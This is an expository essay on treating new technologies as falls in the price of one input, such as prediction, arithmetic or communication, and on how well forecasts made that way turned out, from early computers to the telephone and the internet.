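# Treating new technologies as a fall in the price of one input: how well the forecasts turned out

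## What does it mean to treat a technology as a cheaper input?

An input is anything people use to make or do something else. Coal is an input to steel, an accountant's hours to an audit, and a weather forecast to a farmer's choice of harvest day. Economists often explain a new technology by naming the input it makes cheaper, an approach we call the cheap-input framing. In this view, computers make arithmetic cheaper, the internet makes communication cheaper, and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) makes prediction cheaper. From the fall in price, economists work out what people will use more of and which skills will gain or lose value. The Toronto economist Ajay Agrawal, in Big Think's *A.I economics*, reduces the approach to one question: "What does this technology reduce the cost of?"

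*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016), an article for the *Harvard Business Review* website, briefly sets out the whole method in three steps.

1. **Find what became cheap.** For semiconductors it was arithmetic. For machine learning it is prediction, which these economists define broadly: filling in missing information from available data, whether about the past, the present or the future. Labelling a tumour in a scan as benign or malignant counts as prediction, although nobody is looking ahead in time.
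2. **Expect people to use more of it, including in tasks that never used it.** Shops already forecast demand, so they will forecast more. Driving is the stranger case. Engineers used to steer automatic vehicles with if-then rules, which worked in a warehouse and failed on a city street because nobody could list every situation in advance. Then developers recorded millions of miles of human driving and had the software predict what a human driver would do next.
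3. **Expect complements to gain value and substitutes to lose it.** A substitute is an input that can replace the cheap one. A complement is an input that people use together with it. When arithmetic became cheap, photography moved from chemistry to computation. Demand rose for the hardware and software in digital cameras and fell for film chemicals.

Applied to machine learning, the recipe treats human prediction as a substitute for machine prediction and human judgment as a complement to it. Judgment here means only working out how much each possible outcome of a decision is worth. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) illustrate the difference with credit-card fraud in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, which also includes a formal model of the two. Prediction is estimating the chance that a payment is fraudulent, while judgment is deciding how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer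 compared with letting a thief through.

### An example with numbers

In a made-up example, a bus company spends $20 each time it decides whether to service a bus. Half of that pays an engineer to estimate the chance of a breakdown. The other half pays a manager to weigh stranding a bus full of passengers against taking a bus off the road for a day. Then sensors and software cut the cost of the estimate to $1. The manager still costs $10, so a decision now costs $11.

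How many more decisions the company makes depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. For a price change this large the percentages compound, so the number of decisions is multiplied by the ratio of the old price to the new one, raised to the power of the elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, the company makes (20/11)², or about 3.3, decisions for every one it made before.

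The company has no more buses than before, but it makes more decisions because it used to service many of them on a fixed schedule and now considers each one. In UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, a 2026 podcast interview, Gans uses umbrellas to illustrate this change from following a rule to making decisions. Without a forecast, people always or never carry an umbrella, and with a weather app they can choose each morning.

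Spending on prediction falls from $10 to $3.31 per original decision, even though the company uses far more of it. Spending on judgment rises from $10 to about $33.

With an elasticity of 0.5, the company makes only 1.35 times as many decisions, and spending on judgment still rises modestly, from $10 to $13.48. Total spending on decisions rises from $20 to $36.36 in the first case and falls from $20 to $14.83 in the second. This is the standard textbook result, which Macmillan tabulates for students, that a price cut raises total spending when the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1.

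If the machine also supplies the judgment for another dollar, a decision costs $2. At an elasticity of 2, the company makes a hundred times as many decisions, and the managers earn nothing from them.

| Case | Cost of one decision | Decisions, per original decision | Spending on prediction | Spending on human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $20 | 1 | $10 | $10 |
| Cheap prediction, elasticity 2 | $11 | 3.31 | $3.31 | $33.06 |
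| Cheap prediction, elasticity 0.5 | $11 | 1.35 | $1.35 | $13.48 |
| Machine also judges, elasticity 2 | $2 | 100 | $100 | $0 |
| Machine also judges, elasticity 0.5 | $2 | 3.16 | $3.16 | $0 |

Whether the managers gain or lose depends on whether judgment remains a human job that goes with every prediction. The elasticity affects only the size of the gain. The arithmetic above assumes that every decision takes one estimate and one human judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, support this assumption. They call each prediction task a "perfect complement" to a decision task, because a prediction has no value unless somebody has a decision to make. But they treat the automation of the decision itself as a real possibility, and they conclude that the net effect on labour is an empirical question.

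The example also holds the manager's price at $10, which favors the forecaster. If managers are scarce and their price rises to $15, a decision costs $16 and the company makes only 1.56 times as many. If people who used to make predictions retrain as managers, the price of judgment could fall instead. A reader commenting on the 2016 article argued that displaced coders and bankers would crowd into work that calls for empathy and push its pay down. So "complements gain value" is safest as a claim about demand for the complement. Whether its suppliers earn more per hour depends on how many of them there are.

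### What the forecaster has to supply

The forecaster has to get the $1, the elasticity of 2 and the pairing of prediction with judgment from outside the method.

Forecasters usually get the future price from engineers or by extending a past trend. An error in that price matters less once the price has fallen far. In the bus example, if prediction costs $5 instead of $1, the number of decisions grows 1.8 times instead of 3.3. But forecasting a price of $1 when the true price is ten cents would cause a much smaller error, because the manager's $10 already makes up nearly the whole cost of a decision. Even free prediction would raise the number of decisions only fourfold.

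The elasticity is harder to estimate. As a rule of thumb, according to Macmillan's *The Elasticity of Demand*, demand responds more to price when buyers have more substitutes, when they have more time to adjust and when the good takes a larger share of their budget. But economists measure elasticities from past price changes, mostly small ones. A fall of 90 per cent is far larger than most of those changes, and a use that does not exist yet has no past purchases to measure. In the interview, Gans suggests guessing what people will do when something becomes cheap by looking at the very rich, for whom it is cheap already. This can lower expectations. Enthusiasts expect passengers in self-driving cars to work or sleep, but hardly anyone does either in the back of an Uber, and not all wealthy people hand over their shopping and travel plans to someone else.

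Forecasters also have to identify which inputs are complements, and readers of the 2016 article soon questioned whether judgment is one. One reader suggested that if software can predict what most people would conclude about an ethical question, it can adopt that conclusion, much as a self-driving car adopts what a human driver would do. Another argued that human judgment complements a machine that predicts the state of the world, but a machine that predicts what a person would choose replaces that person's judgment. This seems right, and it is a problem for the article because driving, its main example, is of the second kind. The article does concede that the line between the two cases is blurred. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) showed that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgment and lowers the returns to others,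 so a forecaster has to study a given job to know which type it involves.

### What the forecaster takes for granted

Beyond these three quantities, anyone who uses the recipe relies on some assumptions that mostly go unspoken:

- The cheap version does the same job as the expensive one, so a price captures the whole difference between them.
- The input that became cheap is separable from the rest of the task.
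- People's wants, and the laws they live under, stay the same while the price falls.
- Other inputs remain available at roughly their old prices.
- Firms can use more of the cheap input without first rebuilding themselves around it.
- A person decides where the input goes and what it is for. The Toronto economists do state this one. Their 2019 model reserves judgment for humans, and Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, writes of machine learning that "there is always a human choosing the objective function", the formula that scores a system's outputs during training.

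### How to score a forecast

Some effects of a technology are more of an existing activity at a lower price. Others are qualitative changes: a use that nobody foresaw, a new way of organising work, or a new decision-maker. Critics of cheap-input theories draw this distinction, but so does the economist Carlota Perez, who has a cheap-input theory of her own. In her theory, each technological revolution since the 1770s has had a "key input". *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (Perez, 2009) describes such an input as visibly cheap and getting cheaper, inexhaustible for the foreseeable future, useful nearly everywhere, and able to make capital and labour both cheaper and more powerful. Her list runs from water power through coal, steel and oil to microprocessors. But in her account, people also come to see different opportunities for investment, and firms adopt new forms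 of organisation. For instance, the penny post, the telegraph and national railways turned banking from isolated local houses into national networks of branches, a change that goes beyond sending more letters at a lower price.

Four tests separate what a forecaster got right from what the forecaster missed:

- **Direction:** did use, prices and the value of skills move the way the forecaster expected?
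- **Size:** did they move about as far?
- **Timing:** did they move when the forecaster expected?
- **Kind:** was it the sort of change the forecaster described, or was it a qualitative change that the forecast left out?

A consultant to the bus company forecasts that within five years the company will make three times as many servicing decisions and need far more of its managers' time. Fifteen years later, it makes a third more decisions and uses a third more of their time. The consultant got the direction right but the size and timing wrong. If the bus manufacturer, which receives the sensor data, instead stopped selling buses and rented them out by the hour with servicing included, the company's managers would no longer make those decisions. The consultant would then have been wrong about the kind of change, and a better estimate of the elasticity would not have helped.

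The direction of change is the easiest of the tests, and supporters of the framing tend to rely on it. The 2016 article looks back at the "New Economy" of 1995 and reports that economists expected cheaper search and communication to bring more of both, along with more of the activities that go with them, which is "essentially what happened". Even if that is right, a forecaster could have predicted all of it without knowing how much search and communication would grow, how soon, or in what form. The article acknowledges that the framing does not answer every specific question, and it leaves the speed of change open. Gans has since said that adjustment to AI will probably take decades, for a reason that concerns organisation more than price. If a marketing department becomes able to forecast a surge in demand, the forecast is of little use until the people who supply the goods can respond to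 it.

### True descriptions that forecast badly

Gans's account of the past decade shows that a framing can describe a technology accurately and still be a poor forecasting tool. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, so they fit the three economists' description of AI as a prediction machine. Yet Gans recalls that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, what prediction could do with language was "beyond anyone's wildest expectations". The framing had not led the economists who devised it to expect the most important application.

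Treating a technology as a cheaper input does not identify the new tasks it will be used for. If you know that prediction will be cheap, you can look for tasks that people can turn into prediction problems, but you won't know from that alone that answering a letter is one of them. Somebody has to discover that, and once they have, the framing fits so well that it is easy to forget that it didn't predict this use.

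Philosophers of science have argued over a general version of this. Heather Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* traces how the field came to treat explanation and prediction as separate. She thinks an explanation should help people generate new predictions, though she does not want to revive the old thesis that the two are symmetrical. By that standard, an economist who identifies, after the fact, which input each invention made cheaper should also use that explanation to generate new predictions.

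Almost any new technology can be described as a fall in price. Jerry Hausman's *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (1994) addresses what price a statistician measuring the cost of living should use for a product in the years before it existed. Building on earlier theory by John Hicks and Erwin Rothbarth, the paper uses a "virtual" price just high enough to bring demand to zero. The product's arrival then counts as a fall from the virtual price to the one in the shops. This is sound economics and useful for a price index, but finding the virtual price requires an estimate of the product's demand curve, which normally takes records of people buying it.

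## Did cheap arithmetic predict what computers would do?

The price of arithmetic is as well measured as that of any cheap input. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them with a person doing arithmetic by hand. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

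Adding machines and modern computers do very different work, so Nordhaus linked several measures of performance into one index. He used addition speed for early machines, formulas combining speed with memory for mid-century computers, and timings on sets of real programs for recent ones. Errors could build up across these links, so a colleague also timed an ordinary Dell on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person on that test and 410 billion times as powerful by the index. Nordhaus counted both running costs and capital costs in the cost of each machine.

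Between 1850 and 2006, computing performance improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard. The inflation-adjusted price of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Nearly all of this change came after the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk, and Nordhaus used a statistical test to date the break in the trend to about 1944. In the six decades after the war, the price of computing fell 47 per cent a year relative to wages, compared with 6 per cent a year for electricity in its first half-century. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022 and found that the cost was still falling fast, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

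Nordhaus found no other good or service in the historical record with gains as large as those in computing, so if reasoning from a falling price works for any technology, it should work for computers.

### How many computers would the world need?

The economic historian Rosenberg writes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that before 1950 the prevailing view was that just a few computers could probably satisfy world demand. The best-known version is Thomas Watson of IBM's supposed remark in 1943 about a world market for five computers, but he probably never said it. Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, traced the line back only to a 1981 book of bad predictions. IBM says people misread what Thomas Watson Jr. told stockholders in 1953 about a single model, the 701. His salesmen had expected five orders from a tour of some 20 firms and came home with 18.

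Other people did predict that a few computers would be enough. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, confirms from documents that Aiken, who designed an early automatic calculator at Harvard, once said one or two machines would suffice, but only for one special kind of use. The clearest case comes from Landau (2008), *Three digital computers*, which reproduces a 1969 lecture by Lord Bowden, who had joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950. Bowden had gone to see Douglas Hartree, the most experienced user of calculating machines in England, who told him that the three computers then being built in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do every calculation the country would ever need.

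Expecting little demand for computers was not foolish at the prices of the day. In Nordhaus's figures, a million units of computing power cost about $458 by hand (in 2006 dollars), $92 on the calculators of 1900 to 1939, and still $26 on the typical machine of the 1940s. By the 1960s the same amount cost three cents. Rosenberg, who uses the episode to argue more broadly that the uses of inventions are hard to foresee, is similarly forgiving. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a huge room, and there wasn't much of a market for machines like that.

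So Hartree based his forecast on what arithmetic cost at the time. But even a correct price forecast would not have let him predict what computers would do, because he was counting the calculations that scientists already did by hand, and computers went on to do mostly other things. Aiken made the same mistake as late as 1956. *Bessie*, a history of his Harvard machine, quotes him as saying that if one machine logic turned out to suit both differential equations and department-store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered".

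IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises a 2004 paper by Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho, who read the published forecasts up to 1964. They found that experts underestimated computers only before 1950. In the 1950s experts became wildly optimistic, and their forecasts held up because sales soared too.

### Managers in the 1980s

By the late 1950s some forecasters were predicting how cheap information processing would affect jobs. Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler's "Management in the 1980's", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958, predicted that computers would reduce the number of middle managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, set out the reasoning that Leavitt and Whisler shared with later writers. In this account, middle managers mostly carry information between the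 top of a firm and its operations, so computers can substitute for them. Top managers would then take back the decisions, a few middle managers would join them, and most of the rest would move down into routine work, leaving an organisation chart shaped like an hourglass.

The evidence was mixed. Whisler himself found fewer levels of management in 19 insurance companies that had computerised. But a shoe manufacturer that computerised its planning cut its clerical staff by 17 per cent and increased its managerial staff by more than 22 per cent, and a study of 254 city, county and state governments found that automation added levels. Pinsonneault and Kraemer explain the difference by who controlled the computers. In their account, top managers who made the decisions about computing and much else used computers to cut the middle layer, while middle managers who made those decisions used them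 to add to their own numbers. This is only a conjecture supported by one case study, and most of the older studies never defined "middle manager". If it is right, it is a problem for the cheap-input framing, because firms that faced the same fall in price changed their middle management in opposite ways.

The cuts did come in the 1980s. *Middle Management Downsizing*, Pinsonneault and Kraemer's later study of the same question, reports that nearly all Fortune 1000 firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s. But computers may not have been the cause, and the study lists recession, foreign competition and regulation as rival explanations.

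### Simon's two forecasts

In 1960, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote an essay answering an editor's question about whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) quotes the essay at length. Simon made two forecasts in it, one much better than the other.

One of Simon's forecasts was that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organisation. He had some grounds for confidence, because he had written a program with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw that discovered proofs of theorems. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints a passage in which he counted this as creative and intuitive work. He expected computers to match the brain's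 problem-solving within a decade and thought eyes, hands and legs would take much longer. The date was wrong by half a century, but he seems to have got the order right. In 2026 software drafts contracts and writes programs, while robots still struggle in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Simon based his other forecast, about how firms would use computers, on comparative advantage. People would do the work in which the machine's lead over them was smallest. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand staff, even though the machine is faster at both jobs. By the same logic, computers would make the investment decisions and executives would handle employees' grievances.

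Langlois thinks the essay held up remarkably well, and that's fair on the general point. People did move towards work that needs flexibility, and machines took the well-defined part. Simon's stenographers were an illustration with invented numbers, so it would be unfair to mark him down for them, but their occupation all but disappeared. Managers began typing their own letters, and a firm that has stopped dictating has no use for a fast stenographer, whatever the relative speeds. Simon's method doesn't account for this kind of change because it takes the list of jobs as given.

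### Computers as cheap routine work

Four decades later, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane turned this line of thought into a model and tested it in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They call a task routine if a programmer can write down explicit rules for it, such as monitoring the temperature on a steel line or keeping books. A nonroutine task is one that people can do without being able to state the rules. Computers substitute for workers in routine tasks and complement them in nonroutine ones. For example, a lawyer who can search the case law quickly and completely does better legal research.

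The model puts this in one line:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

The model is Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on nonroutine labour. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable in this equation, so no firm will pay a routine worker more than a computer costs for the same work, and routine pay falls as computers get cheaper. Firms also buy more computing, which makes each hour of nonroutine work, such as problem-solving, more productive and raises the pay for it. If β is one half, halving the price of computers doubles the nonroutine wage. Workers who can do both kinds of task move from routine to nonroutine work.

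This formula is unsuitable for estimating the size of the effects, because with β still at one half, a trillion-fold fall in price would raise the nonroutine wage a trillion-fold. Autor and colleagues used the model to predict the direction of changes and used data to measure their size. They matched the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government handbook that describes what each job demands, to census and survey records of workers from 1960 to 1998. This let them see changes in the work itself as well as in workers' education.

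Routine work declined from the 1970s, while nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. They were too small to be significant in the 1960s, before computers had spread, and sped up in each later decade. They also appeared among both men and women and at every level of education, so they are hard to attribute to growing numbers of graduates or working women. The model can account for 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that 60 per cent came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

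Most of this is explanation after the event. But the same pattern continued for years after 2003, as clerical and factory jobs kept shrinking as a share of American employment while professional and managerial jobs grew. Heather Douglas's standard for explanations is that they should help people make new predictions, and this one did well by that standard.

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) was less accurate about what computers could not do. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque as examples. They also wrote that very few programs could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. Cheque reading was a poor example even then, because in 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T had described a neural network that was reading several million cheques a day for banks. Robotaxis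 now carry paying passengers through American cities, and large language models write persuasive arguments on request.

Autor and colleagues did write "at present" and "(yet)", and a footnote mentions neural networks as a technology under development, but they had no reason to think that the obstacle would fall. They divided tasks by whether anyone could state the rules. Machine learning removed the need to state them, since the program works them out from examples, which takes enormous amounts of arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton note how much computing the latest AI systems need. The economists had derived their list from the falling price of arithmetic, and as that price kept falling, the list became wrong.

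### Bookkeepers, accountants and tellers

The electronic spreadsheet, which went on sale in 1979, is one of the cleanest historical tests of complements. It made recalculating a table of figures much cheaper. Bookkeeping clerks had done this work by hand, while accountants decided which figures to calculate and how to interpret them. The American radio programme *Planet Money* counted about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the mid-2010s than in 1980, and about 600,000 more accountants. The spreadsheet was not the only cause, since payroll and ledger software also replaced clerks, but both changes are in the direction the framing implies. The reason is that demand for budgets was highly elastic, and clients asked for many more once they could change one assumption and see the whole budget update.

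Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, though they could not check a signature or make polite conversation. Yet the number of American tellers did not fall for decades. The economist James Bessen explained that between 1988 and 2004 the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40 per cent more of them. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling and looking after customers. On these figures, there were about 18 tellers (13 × 1.4) for every 20 before, so the extra branches made up for most of the loss, and general growth in banking made up for the rest.

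Economists often end this comforting story there, but the number of tellers then fell from more than half a million around 2010 to roughly 350,000 in the early 2020s. The most likely reason is that customers started banking on their phones, though bank mergers and the aftermath of the 2008 crisis also closed branches. The teller's job was a complement to the branch, which the cash machine had made cheaper to run but the phone made unnecessary for many customers. An economist in 2005 who had correctly identified every substitute and complement of the cash machine would still have missed this decline, because the threat came from another technology.

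### Pictures and songs

The leading example of this framing is photography, which, as Agrawal and his co-authors put it, moved from chemistry to computation. A digital camera's sensor measures how much light falls on each point of a grid and records the results as numbers. Software can then sharpen the picture by comparing each number with its neighbours, or brighten it by multiplying the numbers. Sound works the same way. A compact disc stores 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second for each channel, and software can mix two tracks by adding their measurements.

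In their history of computing, Haigh and Ceruzzi (2021) describe the computer as dissolving other technologies, often along with their business models. Sometimes only the outward form survives, as with digital cameras, which still look like film cameras.

Ada Lovelace predicted one of these uses, music, in the 1840s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* recounts that, writing about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, she suggested that such an engine might compose elaborate pieces. Price played no part in her prediction, since nobody had built or sold the engine. She saw that a machine that follows rules for numbers can follow rules for anything that numbers can represent. Hartree and Aiken did not reach that conclusion, although they had working machines and knew what they cost.

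Price trends help predict a use for computers only after somebody has identified that use. Once Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a working digital camera in 1975, anyone could estimate how much arithmetic and memory a good picture needed and extend the price trends to see roughly when it would become affordable. Nordhaus's index has the same limitation, because it covers only tasks that the computers of each period could perform. He remarks that a physics simulation in the 2000 test suite would have been beyond the dreams of a colleague measuring computers in 1966.

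### The four tests

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few machines will do (about 1949) | Wrong | Wrong by many orders of magnitude | Out of date within ten years | Missed nearly every use outside science |
| Fewer middle managers (Leavitt and Whisler, 1958) | Mixed | Unclear, since studies disagree | Cuts came in the 1980s, cause disputed | Foresaw reorganisation, missed who would control it |
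| Machines able to do every job in a firm (Simon, 1960) | Right | Far too large for 1985 | Decades early | Right that machines would do mental work |
| Less routine work, more nonroutine (Autor and colleagues, 2003) | Right | Well measured, but for years already past | Held for a decade or more | Missed programs that learn their own rules |

The forecasters did best at predicting the direction of change, once they had stopped assuming that people would want only the calculations they already did. Predicting its size was close to hopeless, because when the price falls so far, a small error in the elasticity of demand produces a large error in the forecast. Nordhaus estimates that Americans had about one unit of computing power per hour worked in the middle of the twentieth century and about a trillion by 2005. Over roughly the same period the price fell by a factor of about 190 billion. If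 price alone had driven the increase, which it did not, the elasticity of demand would be just above 1. A forecaster in 1950 who knew exactly how far the price would fall, but guessed an elasticity of 0.9 instead of 1, would have been too low by a factor of about 13. For a 10 per cent price cut, the same mistake would have put the forecast off by about one per cent.

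## Did cheap communication predict the effects of the telephone and the internet?

The penny post, the telegraph, the telephone, radio and the internet each made communication cheaper, and each time somebody forecast the consequences. In May 1879 a House of Commons committee on electric lighting asked William Preece, the electrician of the British Post Office, whether the public would adopt the telephone on a large scale. He answered "I think not" and explained that Americans needed the telephone more because Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hello?*).

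Preece treated the telephone as a substitute for an errand boy, and there is little to gain from replacing errand boys where they are cheap. *Inventing telephone usage* (Kay, 2014) sets out the rest of his case, which was also sensible. The Post Office's fastest telegraphs sent 300 words a minute, compared with 15 to 20 in most other countries, and London had twelve postal deliveries a day.

His view of the prices holds up fairly well. *Troublesome telephony*, an article on early British telephone users, puts a year's subscription at £15 to £20 in most towns and the wage of the youngest telegraph boys in London at seven shillings a week, or about £18 a year. So a boy cost slightly less than a telephone in London, where the subscription was £20, and he could also carry parcels and go to any address. A Londoner who bought a telephone in August 1880 could reach only about 650 other subscribers.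 One Leeds solicitor gave up his telephone because walking was quicker for nine out of ten of the offices he wanted to reach.

Preece mistakenly valued the telephone at the cost of the messages it would replace. A messenger boy can bring back an answer, but two people on the telephone can interrupt each other, bargain and change their minds. Each new subscriber also makes the telephone more useful to existing subscribers, so demand can grow even if the price stays the same.

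The effect of a price cut is much easier to forecast when the product stays the same, as it did with the telegram. In October 1885 the Post Office halved the standard price from a shilling to sixpence, and traffic rose from about 33 million messages a year to just over 50 million. That implies an elasticity of about 0.6, or somewhat less if traffic would have grown anyway. A forecaster could have used that figure to predict the effect of another cut in the price of telegrams, but not the effects of the telephone, because a telephone's usefulness depended on how many other people had one.

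Preece was right for longer than his reputation suggests. Britain had only 26,219 telephones at the end of 1887, compared with 158,732 in the United States, and fewer than half of British households had one as late as 1970. But some of his contemporaries forecast much better, as the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool found when he collected early predictions about the telephone.

Guglielmo Marconi, who built the first successful radio business, also expected his invention to do an existing job. According to Rosenberg, he thought steamship companies, newspapers and navies would use it to send private messages between points that wires could not connect. In 1915 J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, forecast much the same role for the wireless telephone.

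IPBiz's *Did Marconi foresee more than point-to-point radio?* (2004) argues that Marconi's business should not be confused with his understanding of the technology. He knew that anyone with a receiver could listen, because amateurs did. After the Titanic sank in 1912, the US Navy intercepted messages telling the surviving radio operator to save his story for the *New York Times*. This is a fair defence of Marconi as an engineer, but it also shows where his forecast went wrong. Open reception was a defect for a company selling private messages, but broadcasters built their business on it.

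Rosenberg also tells of a man who later became a leader of the broadcasting industry. The only regular use he could think of for radio was broadcasting Sunday sermons, because nobody but preachers regularly addressed a mass audience. He had looked for existing activities that radio could make cheaper, and there were hardly any.

### The death of distance

Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, published *The Death of Distance* in 1997 and set out the reasoning in *Byte ride to everywhere*, a newspaper article from the same period. BT cut its price for a three-minute call from London to New York from £3.30 in 1986 to just under 63p about a decade later. She thought this fall was less important than the prospect that the price would stop depending on distance. Sending a ship or a plane further costs more, but she expected that eventually this would not be true of an electronic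 message.

From this she forecast that any job done with a keyboard and a screen could move anywhere in the world, within the limits of time zones. Small firms would sell to scattered customers with unusual tastes. Governments would find it harder to tax people and to censor what they read. Poor countries would catch up as information reached them. In the 2001 edition she also forecast that people would increasingly work from home and go to the office to network, brainstorm and gossip, according to Laser Focus World's *The death of distance* (2001), which lists ten developments from the book.

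Economists tested the broad idea on trade in goods, using what they call the gravity equation. Chaney (2013), in *The Gravity Equation in International Trade*, calls it one of the most robust findings in economics. In its simplest form,

trade between A and B = k × (GDP of A × GDP of B) / distance^θ

where k is a constant and θ measures how strongly distance holds trade back. If distance were dying, θ would fall towards zero.

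*The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (Disdier and Head, 2008) collected 1,467 estimates of θ from 103 papers. The average was about 0.9, so doubling the distance between two countries cuts their trade by about 46 per cent. After adjustment for differences in samples and methods, the effect rose around the middle of the twentieth century and stayed high. *On the conservation of distance in international trade* (Berthelon and Freund, 2008) found that θ had increased by about 10 per cent since 1985. *The Persistence of the Distance Effect in Trade* (Dhanani, 2026) added 94 papers to the 2008 collection, for 2,700 estimates in all, and also found no decline.

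Economists have data on an earlier period when distance came to matter less. Jacks (2009), in *Revisiting the death of distance*, measured how much wheat prices differed between cities. The effect of distance on that gap was 83 per cent smaller in 1900–1910 than in 1800–1810, and most of the fall came after 1870. The telegraph was only one likely cause, along with better ships and the gold standard.

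This evidence is less damaging to Cairncross than it looks, because the estimates cover goods that have to be shipped and she was mostly writing about information. Also, if trade became easier by the same proportion at every distance, it would grow everywhere but θ would stay constant. Berthelon and Freund link the rise in θ partly to how easily buyers can substitute one seller's goods for another's. When buyers can switch easily, a small difference in shipping cost moves more trade. Cheap communication may therefore have made some buyers more sensitive to distance by helping them compare suppliers.

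Distance did come to matter somewhat less for information. Economists used more than two million patent citations to measure how long inventors took to cite a patent from another country. Between 1975 and 1989, American inventors took about 14 per cent longer than Germans to cite a German patent for the first time, compared with about 5 per cent longer in the 1990s. Inventors' tendency to cite compatriots faster was weaker in computing than in older fields such as chemicals.

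Online shopping gives the clearest comparison. In work summarised on VoxEU, Andreas Lendle and three co-authors compared all eBay transactions between 62 countries from 2004 to 2007 with ordinary trade in similar goods, across 40 product categories. The effect of distance was 65 per cent smaller on eBay. If θ, the elasticity of trade with respect to distance, is 0.9 offline, it is about 0.3 on eBay, where doubling the distance would cut trade by 20 per cent instead of 46.

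The eBay buyers still paid for postage, often on single items, so cheaper shipping is an unlikely explanation. The difference was largest for sellers in countries that buyers knew little about or that had a reputation for corruption, and distance mattered less for sellers with high ratings. Lendle and colleagues conclude that eBay made it easier to find and trust strangers. That is close to what Cairncross expected, although part of the effect came from ratings by past buyers, which were a new way of organising trust as well as a cheaper way to pass on information.

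### Why cheap messages lead to more meetings

In *A short history of the future* (net.wars, 2019), the journalist Wendy Grossman reports that Cairncross thought she had missed the importance of physical closeness and the complexity of local supply chains. Three of the world's six most valuable companies at the time sold the technology that was supposed to make location irrelevant, yet had their headquarters within 15 miles of each other in Silicon Valley.

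The economists Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser argued that electronic messages complement meetings as well as replacing them, an explanation Slate applied to phones and email. Suppose a consultant has ten clients and meets each of them four times a year, for 40 meetings. Email replaces half of the meetings with each client but lets her look after thirty clients, so she now holds 60 meetings. With only fifteen clients, she would hold 30. Email raises her total only if it more than doubles the number of her clients.

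Whether messages and meetings are complements or substitutes depends on a quantity that can't be inferred from the price of a message. *Slate* supports its argument mainly with observations, such as busy conferences and high property prices in New York. Remote work later provided better evidence, which partly contradicts that argument.

The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimated from surveys that Americans worked 28 per cent of paid days at home in mid-2023, about four times the 2019 share and ten times the mid-1990s share. Cairncross got the direction right, and the hybrid week, with the office kept for meetings and company, is close to what she described. But video calls had been free since the mid-2000s, and home working took off only when the pandemic forced employers to try it. Crafts (2005) had already concluded in *The 'Death of Distance'* that cheap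 communication greatly increased trade in services without making all locations equally attractive. That seems to hold for people who work from home too, since many of them still have to live within reach of an office they visit twice a week.

### Nothing to say to each other

In one of the most ridiculed forecasts about the internet, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that its growth would soon slow drastically. By 2005 or so, he wrote, its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. The forecast appeared in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998), in the June issue of the technology magazine *Red Herring*.

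Enthusiasts relied on Metcalfe's law, the rule that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of members. Ten times as many members means about a hundred times as many pairs who could talk. Krugman reasoned from demand, replying that "most people have nothing to say to each other". If each person talks to the same twenty people however large the network gets, ten times the members means only ten times the conversations.

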